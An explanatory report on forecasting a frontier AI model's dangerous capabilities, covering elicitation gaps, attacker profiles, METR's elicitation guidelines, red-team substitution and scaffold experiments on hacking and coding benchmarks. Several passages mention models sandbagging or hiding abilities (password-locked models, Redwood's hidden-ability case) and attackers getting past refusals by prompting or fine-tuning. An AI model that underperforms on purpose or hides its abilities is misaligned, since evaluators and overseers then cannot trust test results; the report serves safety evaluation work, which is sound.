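# Allowing for post-training gains when forecasting a frontier AI model's dangerous capabilities

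## How a model's measured abilities grow after training

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most are large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and which people use to answer questions, write software or operate a computer. Some of these abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding and exploiting flaws in computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers test for such abilities, and anyone who wants to know whether a planned model will be safe has to forecast them before training. The forecast also has to cover the period after release, because people keep finding better instructions, tools and supporting software for existing models. As a result, the same model can often do more a year later than it did in its developer's tests.

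### From the training run to daily use

A model's training starts with pretraining, the main training run. A large computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on much smaller sets of examples and tasks, so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and works through hard problems in steps. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then bring out. Pachocki concedes that newer methods can blur the line between the phases.

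METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, compared developers' safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes testing during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages of release, with a safety review before each advance. The stages are research in sealed-off computing environments, practical work by the company's employees, and use by outside people and organisations.

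Tests of a model do not settle what it can do, because people can later give it tools, better instructions or further training. Suppose someone pastes two hundred household receipts into a chat window and asks for the total. The model answers directly, skips a few receipts and gets the total wrong. A tester who saw only this attempt would report that the model could not add up receipts. A neighbour then takes the same model, with the same weights, and connects it to a calculator. She has it list every receipt before adding and lets it check the list twice, and it gets the total right. An accounting firm later trains a copy on a few thousand old files, and that copy can also pick out the receipts that count against tax.

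*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or fine-tuning. The neighbour and the firm both did this. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes. *Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens, and a *token budget* is the most text it may read and write in one attempt. The neighbour's double-checking used more inference compute and a larger token budget. *Fine-tuning*, the firm's method, is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of data or tasks. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed and what a specified actor could get from the same model.

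A *post-training enhancement* is any method that improves a model's performance after its main training run without training a new model. Enhancements can come from anyone and at any later date, not only from the developer's own post-training phase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts them into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Researchers compare enhancements by *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement. Others track ability by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

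OpenAI's figures suggest that a model's abilities can grow considerably with little change in its pretraining score. That score, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the published numbers, which are logarithms of perplexity, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and the blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, also lists among the metric's drawbacks that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises abilities without changing perplexity. A forecaster who looks only at the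 pretraining score will therefore miss a great deal, though these figures don't show what outsiders can add to a model after release, because GPT-5.2 was a new product that included years of OpenAI's own work.

### The case a developer makes before training

A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous ability at which a policy or rule requires stronger protection or a halt. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* uses simple thresholds based on test scores. The developer checks that its most advanced models score below them, and stricter measures come into force if they do not. The framework deliberately sets these thresholds low because simple tests are only a rough proxy for risky abilities. The developer also derives scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to scores, to forecast how much training would carry a model past the thresholds. The *safety margin*, or safety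 buffer, is the distance a policy requires between the forecast or measured ability and the threshold.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to older, safety-critical industries. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system. A *pre-training case* is an early safety case, written before training, that uses evidence to argue that the planned model will be acceptably safe. Its author has no model to test and must reason from earlier ones.

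A company's board might ask for a forecast that allows for post-training gains. At OpenAI, a committee of the parent foundation's board may oversee safety decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company says it wants structured safety documentation in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

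A regulator might also ask for such a forecast. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, puts risk assessment first among five principles for a future law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his proposal as mandatory assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, with government power to block models it judges unsafe. Current duties appear to start later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

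A proposed international licensing body would require such a case before it let a run begin. The closest industry proposal is voluntary. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and check one another's safety claims, but he has not said where the first limit should be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

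### Three errors that look alike

If a model turns out more dangerous than its pre-training case allowed, the forecast of the trained model may have been wrong, the test at release may not have drawn out all of the model's abilities, or someone may have invented a better method afterwards. The made-up numbers below are for a hacking test on which the policy's threshold is 60 points.

| Stage | Score | Rise | Reason for the rise |
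|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | 40 | | |
| Developer's test at release | 45 | 5 | The forecast was too low |
| Best result that known methods could have given on release day | 52 | 7 | The test drew out too little |
| Best result a year later | 62 | 10 | People invented new methods |

A margin for later gains should cover only the last 10 points. Forecast error should be handled with a range of uncertainty around the forecast and a fresh measurement once the model exists. Weak testing calls for better testing or, failing that, a separate allowance. A developer who predicted the later gains perfectly but ignored weak testing would add 10 to the test score of 45 and declare the model safe at 55, yet the model would still cross the threshold within the year. It is just as easy to overestimate. The elicitation gap for a user at the end of that year is 17 points, including 7 from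 weak testing, so an analyst who attributes all 17 to later inventions and then adds an allowance for weak testing counts those 7 points twice.

Before training, one error can also add to another. The forecast of 40 is based on tests of older models, so if those tests underestimated what the models could do, that underestimate carries over into the forecast.

It can be hard to tell whether a gain reflects a weak initial test or a later invention. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such gain, by GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In the first published results, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. How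 to classify this gain depends on whether a competent tester could have built the scaffold at the time of the first test. Anyone making a case has to fix a date and a standard of competence, or they can classify the same gain either way to suit their argument.

A forecast can miss an ability entirely, as well as get a score wrong. According to Pachocki, nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He expects more to appear when models reach scores between 0.68 and 0.7. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports him saying that OpenAI does not know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them. Adding a margin for later gains to a hacking test score does not protect against an ability that no test measures.

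### Why a test result is a lower bound

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been held back by a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too small a token budget. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, treats any claim about a model's abilities that omits the elicitation method as a claim about one testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, so that others can see what the testers didn't try.

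The bound applies to the tasks in the test and is much weaker evidence about harm. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It should do about as well on further questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from the set. Performance outside the set may be higher, or it may be lower because test tasks can be narrow and the answers may have leaked into the training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that such flaws create uncertainty and do not prove that a hidden dangerous ability exists. A reviewer who treated every failed test as a concealed success would be overcorrecting. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

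### What evaluations cannot do, and what a case would need

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations in general cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately does not solve this, because a model that narrowly fails at every part might still pick up the missing skill from material in a user's prompt.

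Barnett and Thiergart also deny that evaluations can reliably forecast what future models will do. Developers usually look for precursor abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and assume that further scaling is safe while the precursors are absent. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this can fail. A model may progress from the precursor to the dangerous ability between two tests, or it may gain both at the same time. A better elicitation method may also improve both at once, so a model can reach the dangerous ability without any increase in training compute.

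The objection is hard to answer if a case must establish an absolute ceiling on a model's abilities. A case about misuse needs less, even by the paper's account, because evaluators have to consider only what human attackers could elicit. If the evaluators are better at this than the attackers, their failure to produce a dangerous result is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators might have versions of the model without safety training, or the right to fine-tune it, while the public has only monitored access. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. It is also doubtful against a state's intelligence service, whose skill outsiders cannot judge.

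How much a forecast must assume is the subject of a companion paper. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe: the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, the test tasks are necessary steps towards the dangerous ones, and elicitation was adequate. For a model that does not yet exist the list grows to seven:

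- the evaluators have covered the routes to harm that the next model might open;
- the test tasks measure the precursor abilities well;
- a model cannot acquire the dangerous ability without the precursors;
- the evaluators have adequately elicited the precursors in current models;
- the gap in training compute between precursor and danger is wide enough for tests to catch the one before the other;
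- the evaluators track everything that raises ability, including data, architecture and algorithms as well as compute;
- their forecasts are accurate enough to rely on.

The authors think developers could meet the tracking condition if the law required them to report honestly. They see no rigorous support at present for the claims that precursors must come first and that the gap is wide enough. A forecaster could earn trust in its accuracy through a track record, but the authors found no such record in 2024. They want developers to publish their assumptions where that is safe, outside experts to review them, and regulators to halt development if those assumptions are poorly justified.

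To account for later gains, the tracking condition must extend beyond the paper's examples to tools, scaffolds, inference compute and fine-tuning by people the developer does not control. Forecasters cannot list methods that nobody has invented, but they can estimate how fast new methods have raised scores in the past and assume a rate for the period ahead. The case then supports only the limited conclusion that a named class of actors, with stated access and resources, will probably not bring this model to the threshold before a stated date, provided the weights stay secure. A reviewer can check each part of that conclusion, and the developer can withdraw it when one part fails.

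None of this applies to a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because there is no human attacker to use as a benchmark. The relevant limit is what the model itself can do, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify the claim that testers have reached it.

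## Deciding whose gains to count, and for how long

A student with a chat account, a criminal group with a million dollars and the developer's own engineers will get different results from the same weights. The author of a pre-training case therefore begins by specifying four things:

- the actor: the person or group whose gains count, and what they already know how to do;
- the access: a chat window, a paid programming interface, a fine-tuning service or the weights themselves;
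- the budget: the money, computation and working time the actor can spend;
- the period: the dates between which new methods may reach the actor.

Few published policies are this specific. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. One of the most specific is from Magic, a company that builds coding models. It describes someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months, and $1 million on computing, to break critical infrastructure.

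The three months are the attacker's working time, which is separate from the period. If a model's weights stay available for five years, an attacker can begin a three-month project in the fifth year and use that year's methods.

### Describing the actor

Zhang describes an actor by six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The levels of AI skill correspond closely to kinds of enhancement. At the lowest level, a person writes prompts in someone else's product. At the next, they run their own copy of a model, and above that they build software that lets the model call tools and work in many steps. An expert changes the weights by fine-tuning, and a pioneer invents new methods.

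The money levels run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and Zhang based the boundaries on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang concedes that records of the most expensive attacks are sparse. The attackers in these records also had no AI to spend money on, so the records are better evidence of how much such groups can raise than of how they would divide it between AI and other expenses.

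A label such as "moderately capable" hides differences that matter for the forecast. Zhang compares a radicalised microbiology graduate with a gang of five. The graduate works alone for months, with a university laboratory and almost no money. The gang has moderate funds, can build software around a model and wants a payoff within a week. Later gains would reach the graduate mainly through products that anyone can use. The gang could assemble a new scaffold from published code, but would have only days to get it working.

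### What each actor can do to the model

METR (2024) points out in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* that the developer's own staff, people who steal a model's weights and people who download openly released weights can all modify the model. Users of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, are mostly limited to prompts and tools, but that limit is weaker than it sounds because a popular model has many users trying different approaches.

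Attackers with the same kind of access to a model may still get different results from it, depending on their skill and money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that attackers differ in technical ability, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computation they can afford for demanding methods. One such method is to have several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The table applies these distinctions to four actors.

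| | Ordinary user of a hosted model | Well-funded misuser of a hosted model | Holder of stolen or released weights | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, often copied from others | Yes, after systematic trials | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and scaffolds | Mostly ready-made products | Purpose-built | Purpose-built, if they have the skill | Purpose-built, including unpublished ones |
| Large token budgets and many attempts | Up to the limits of a subscription | As much as the money buys before the developer closes the accounts | As much as their own or rented hardware allows | Usually the most of the four |
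| Fine-tuning | Rarely | Only if the developer sells it as a service, and subject to its checks | Yes, without checks | Yes, with the original data and training software |
| Getting past refusals | By prompts | By prompts, or through a fine-tuning service | By fine-tuning | Directly |
| Period that counts | Until the next test | Until the next test | No end | Until the next test, or the next change it makes itself |

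A case about misuse of a hosted model has to hold for the best-equipped attacker who could plausibly get an account, even though most users are ordinary. People who hold the weights are not always the most dangerous actors. Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, with one high-end chip costing roughly $40,000 by Zhang's figures, so a lone thief may get less out of a stolen copy than a rich group gets through paid accounts.

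The developer belongs in the table even if nobody there intends harm. METR's example protocol, a companion to the guidelines, treats internal use of a model, and even possession of its weights, as actions that a developer should check against its thresholds. The developer's own gains are also easier to forecast, because it knows when its engineers have built a better scaffold and can test the model with that scaffold before anyone uses it.

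### How long the gains count

For a hosted model, the period should run until the next test, plus the time the developer needs to respond to the result. Developers' policies set different intervals between tests. At each test, the developer can measure the model again with the newest methods and, if the score has risen too far, tighten its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. If tests are six months apart and a response takes one month, the case has to cover seven months of new methods.

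A change in access can end the period early. If the developer connects the model to a web browser or begins to sell fine-tuning partway through, users can do things that the last test did not cover, so the developer needs to run a new test before making the change.

These options disappear once the weights are public. Anyone can copy the weights, fine-tune them and pass them on, and the developer cannot see this happening, repair the safeguards or recall the model. People can also apply methods invented in any later year to the old weights, so an author who limits the forecast to two years has to explain what happens after that. The author could argue that newer models will by then offer everyone the same ability, so the old weights will add nothing. That argument depends on a forecast of other developers' models, and Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often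 hard to establish.

Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as releasing them, and the developer may not notice the theft. Without evidence that the weights are secure, a safety case for a hosted model has to include the gains a thief could make.

The period also needs a start date, which should be the day the model is released. Suppose an author writes a case in January for a model due out in July. By July, people will have methods that the author had not heard of in January. Gains from those methods belong in the forecast of what the model can do at release, not in the allowance for later gains.

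### METR's elicitation guidelines

Once the forecaster has named the actor whose gains count, evaluators can decide how much effort to put into a test. METR's guidelines aim for a score that reflects the abilities people could plausibly give the model with moderate post-training enhancement, without requiring evaluators to do all of that enhancement themselves. METR presented the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

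The evaluators first divide their tasks into development tasks and test tasks. They may use the development tasks as often as they like to improve prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but they keep the test tasks for the final measurement. This guards against counting improvements that work only on the development tasks.

At a minimum, evaluators should fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act on its own, and give it the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in steps, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its working memory. If the model still handles basic agent work noticeably worse than the previous generation did, the elicitation falls short. Evaluators who have several versions of the model or scaffold should report results for the strongest.

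They then read the failed attempts and ask which failures further work could fix. METR distinguishes three kinds.

| Failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
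| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: a fix that helps here may do harm elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluators treat it as spurious |

Evaluators can stop working on the development tasks when they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of real failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after fixing the five biggest causes of failure. They then run the test tasks, and an outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that each remaining failure has an explanation and that the evaluators tried to fix any they had seen before.

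Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators overfitted the scaffold to the development tasks. If the overall score drops after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. Evaluators can also try the whole elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide its ability unless it sees a password. A good procedure recovers the full ability without the password.

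Evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR would like both declarations checked afterwards, by having a second team try to beat the score and by comparing the projection with what later agents achieved.

Under METR's example protocol, the token budget for a task should be worth at least twice what it would cost to have a human do it, and the whole evaluation should take about a month and cost a few million dollars. If a developer's team cannot improve a model's performance much in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with AI agents may later make gains easy that are hard now. A month of testing cannot measure that progress,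 so the forecaster has to predict it.

The protocol also adjusts the score to the action the developer is considering. A developer that wants to release the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by outsiders, as OpenAI tried to do before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025.

### Replacing the attacker with a test actor

Barnett and Thiergart accept that if an evaluator fails to get a dangerous result, that is some evidence that weaker attackers would fail too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* turns this into a procedure in which the developer tests the model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the attackers the developer is worried about. The stand-in is usually a red team, a group that plays the attacker.

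Whether the replacement is good enough depends on how its labour and skill compare with the attackers'. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try, and each member is probably more skilled. A reviewer can check such a comparison if the case specifies the attacker.

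The comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. Redwood Research worries that scaffolds and post-training methods might improve radically, making an openly released model much more dangerous over time. A developer probably cannot assemble a red team that represents all the world's machine-learning researchers. The post proposes that developers forecast the improvements and repeat the test at intervals, treating conditions as fixed in between. Each time, the red team can use the same published research as the terrorists, so it can keep its lead over them even when other researchers find methods the team would not have found.

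Repeated tests protect people only if the developer can act on the results, which is why the post makes secure servers a condition. If the weights have been released, the developer might discover a new danger but be unable to remove it, so the safety argument depends on the original forecast. The substitution is even harder to justify in a safety case made before training, because the red team can attack only earlier models.

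Redwood Research describes a similar substitution for a model that might hide its abilities. The developer builds and tests a version that behaves as badly as the real model plausibly could. Redwood considers this much harder to justify than the comparison between people. Fine-tuning may fail to stop the model from hiding its abilities if it underperforms only on a few important tasks, or if human trainers cannot recognise its best work.

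### How much effort is enough

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers set a less cautious standard, which is the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They see no clear point at which evaluators should stop, because some further improvement can always be found. Evaluators could err on the side of caution by doing more and better work than the attacker would, but the researchers call this "likely too conservative" and think the effort would do more for safety elsewhere. They leave open how much enhancement is enough.

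In principle this is compatible with Redwood Research's argument, since a red team that exactly matched the attacker would be as dangerous as the attacker. But nobody can measure an attacker's effort exactly, so a team that aims to match it will sometimes fall short without knowing. DeepMind's position is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can correct such an error at the next test. The argument for outdoing the attacker is much stronger for released weights, because the developer can't correct the error after release. OpenAI's 2025 policy, as Zhang quotes it, takes a middle course by aiming for the high end of what attackers could be expected to elicit.

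### Mistakes that show up in review

In Zhang's survey, the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction, and others used terms such as "well-resourced" without giving a figure. DeepSeek and MiniMax release their models' weights, so the models stay in circulation permanently, but the two companies had published almost nothing of this kind.

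A policy can have the right principle but lack the numbers needed to apply it. Microsoft's framework ties elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers the company has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave this approach 75% and asked for more detail on what those resources are and how much computation goes into fine-tuning. Without figures, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model should have five attempts at a task or a hundred.

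Testers may also choose a small budget to save money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. That may be enough for comparing products, but Magic's imagined attacker has $1 million. AISI notes that a single score doesn't show how much computation the testers allowed, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that low-budget tests may miss abilities that appear only at larger budgets. In 2024, METR chose its figure of twice the human cost partly because agents then made little use of larger budgets, so that figure needs checking before it is used today. A small budget is fine if the specified actor could not afford a larger one.

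The attacker's money will also buy more model use later in the forecast period. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that thorough tests of a new ability are expensive, while running a model with that ability soon becomes much cheaper. An author who assumes the attacker has $50,000 should therefore convert it into tokens at the price expected near the end of the period.

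A forecaster can also count gains twice by starting from a score produced by METR's procedure. That score may already include some future gains, because evaluators may count a spurious failure as a success. Suppose a model scores 41 points, and evaluators raise this to 45 for refusals that they expect outsiders to remove. The forecaster then finds that earlier models gained 10 points in the year after release, 4 of them from people removing refusals. Adding all 10 to 45 would count those 4 points twice, giving 55 when the evidence supports 51. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the score itself will be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious.

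Gains can also be counted twice in the budget. If the author has already used next year's lower prices to calculate how much computation the attacker can buy, a separate allowance for cheaper computation counts the fall in price again. A reviewer can catch both errors if the case lists each gain with its actor and date, and states whether the starting score already includes it.

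## Measuring gains from prompts, tools and scaffolds

A forecaster who lists each expected gain also needs to estimate its size. To measure a gain from prompts, tools or scaffolds, an evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks twice, changing only one thing between runs, and compares the scores.

### Changing one thing at a time

A scaffold has several layers: the instructions the model reads, the tools it can call, the loop that controls when it plans, acts and stops, and the record of earlier steps it sees at each new step. An evaluator who changes them all at once learns the total gain but not which layers produced it, and so can't tell whether an outsider could copy the gain with a new prompt or would need weeks of programming.

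The evaluator also has to report how uncertain the difference is. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three openly released models on 642 programming tasks, each in three scaffolds. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in the mini-swe-agent scaffold that it failed in Pi, and 21 in Pi that it failed in mini-swe-agent. The two scaffolds gave the same result on the other 606 tasks, so Pi was ahead by 6 tasks, or 0.9 percentage points. Only the 36 tasks with different results add to the uncertainty, and the standard error is about √36 ÷ 642, or 0.9 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true difference could be anything from 2.8 points in Pi's favour to 0.9 points in mini-swe-agent's.

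Small tests are much noisier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 15 tasks for each combination of model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%, a loss of four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87%, a gain of two tasks, in a rerun with nothing changed. An evaluator who runs 15 tasks once cannot tell a modest scaffold gain from chance.

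Reporting the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds introduces an upward bias, because the gap can never be negative and chance alone would produce one even if the scaffolds were equally good. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds with five models on questions that require web browsing and file reading, and found a gap of up to 28 points for one model, Claude Opus 4.7. Starace tried each question three times to reduce the noise, and estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time.

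Two other features of the study make the 28-point gap hard to use as a forecast. The figure leaves out runs interrupted by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold on these questions also had a different web tool from the other two, so the comparison changed both the tools and the loop.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR ran an early experiment of this kind to help developers decide how much safety margin to add for later enhancements. METR tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment drew an unusually clear line between the developer's contribution and that of outsiders.

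METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including building a simple web service, repairing faulty servers, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. It had not used any of them to develop its agents. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a shortage of tokens does not explain the failures.

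The four scaffolds grew more complex in steps:

- "basic" had a short prompt and could run commands and Python code;
- "chat" used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls;
- "all tools" added file editing, web browsing, image reading and tools for structured reasoning;
- "all tools + RM" generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a fine-tuned copy of the same model, trained on 8,947 human ratings.

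METR first kept the basic scaffold fixed and changed the model, from the raw pretrained GPT-4 to the June 2023 version. It then kept the June version and tested it with progressively more advanced scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | Success rate | Source of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-4, basic | 5±2% | |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic | 30±6% | OpenAI's post-training |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools + RM | 38±6% | METR's scaffolds |

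OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and anyone writing a safety case should worry about the upper end of that range.

METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it included some families of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. This exaggerates differences between agents of roughly that ability. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and more work on them would probably have raised its starting score of 5%.

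Other weaknesses might make the estimates too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had probably optimised its model less for those, so outsiders would have more room for easy improvements there. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. It had also put more effort into its GPT-4 agents than into its GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, which may have inflated the difference between the two models and made the other gains look small by comparison.

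METR tentatively concluded that a model competently fine-tuned to act as an agent is hard to improve dramatically, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who uses a ready-made scaffold can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities without noticing.

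A pre-training case should include the rise from 5% to 30% in its forecast of what the model will do at release, since the developer will certainly post-train it. Only the 8-point gain resembles what outsiders might add later.

### Larger gains on hacking tests

In the same year, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, found a much larger gain on InterCode-CTF. This is a set of high-school-level "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver looks for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group's agent solved 95% of the tasks, compared with 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier work.

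Those four figures come from different models and slightly different task lists, so they do not measure a scaffold gain. The Palisade team's own runs come closer to measuring one because they keep the model's weights fixed. GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 tasks in the original scaffold with ten attempts at each, and 79 in the team's improved scaffold with only five. The team describes the work behind this gain of 42 percentage points as weeks of fairly plain agent design.

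The team then changed one element of its best agent at a time. No single change to the scaffold reduced the number of tasks solved by more than 8 out of 85, so the gain came from many small improvements. The absolute scores may be too high. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got 9 tasks right. Seven of those were probably easy, but some answers may have been in the training data.

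Google's Project Naptime shows the same pattern in its results on buffer overflows, and it also raised the best score on a test of more advanced memory flaws from 24% to 76%. Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe the improvement on the whole benchmark as up to twentyfold, but that figure comes from the buffer overflows alone. The score on the advanced test only tripled, although it rose by 52 points. Glazunov and Brand also thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect real security research.

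Much of the difference from METR's 8 points probably comes from the starting scaffold. InterCode's original design gave the model ten actions and showed it only its last few steps, with the output truncated. The Palisade team found that agents often had the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. METR's basic scaffold was also simple, but it did not stop the model from finishing.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench

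SWE-bench measures how well agents fix reported faults in real software projects, and many teams have built scaffolds for it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the scores over time of the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold and the strongest agent built outside AISI. In a ReAct scaffold, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The difference in scores peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

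Historically, a new model in a simple scaffold scored lower than the best agent of the previous generation. A developer who tested only with a simple scaffold would therefore have expected certain scores only from its next model, when outsiders could already get them from the current one.

The two series had begun to converge by AISI's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI could not determine why, and the possible causes lead to different forecasts. If scaffolds add less because the models now plan and correct themselves, forecasters can make a smaller allowance for later gains. If the benchmark is saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to rise much, scaffolds may still help just as much on harder tasks. If scaffold builders have not yet caught up with the latest models, the gap will widen again within months.

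Dan and colleagues' results give some support to two of these explanations. Across all 642 tasks, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so no scaffold could have raised their scores much.

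The benchmark's 51 hardest tasks leave more room for improvement. Inkling solved 21 of them in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a difference of 22 percentage points, so the easy tasks had hidden most of the scaffold's effect. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in each of the three scaffolds even though it had room to improve, so the choice among them seems to make little difference for that model.

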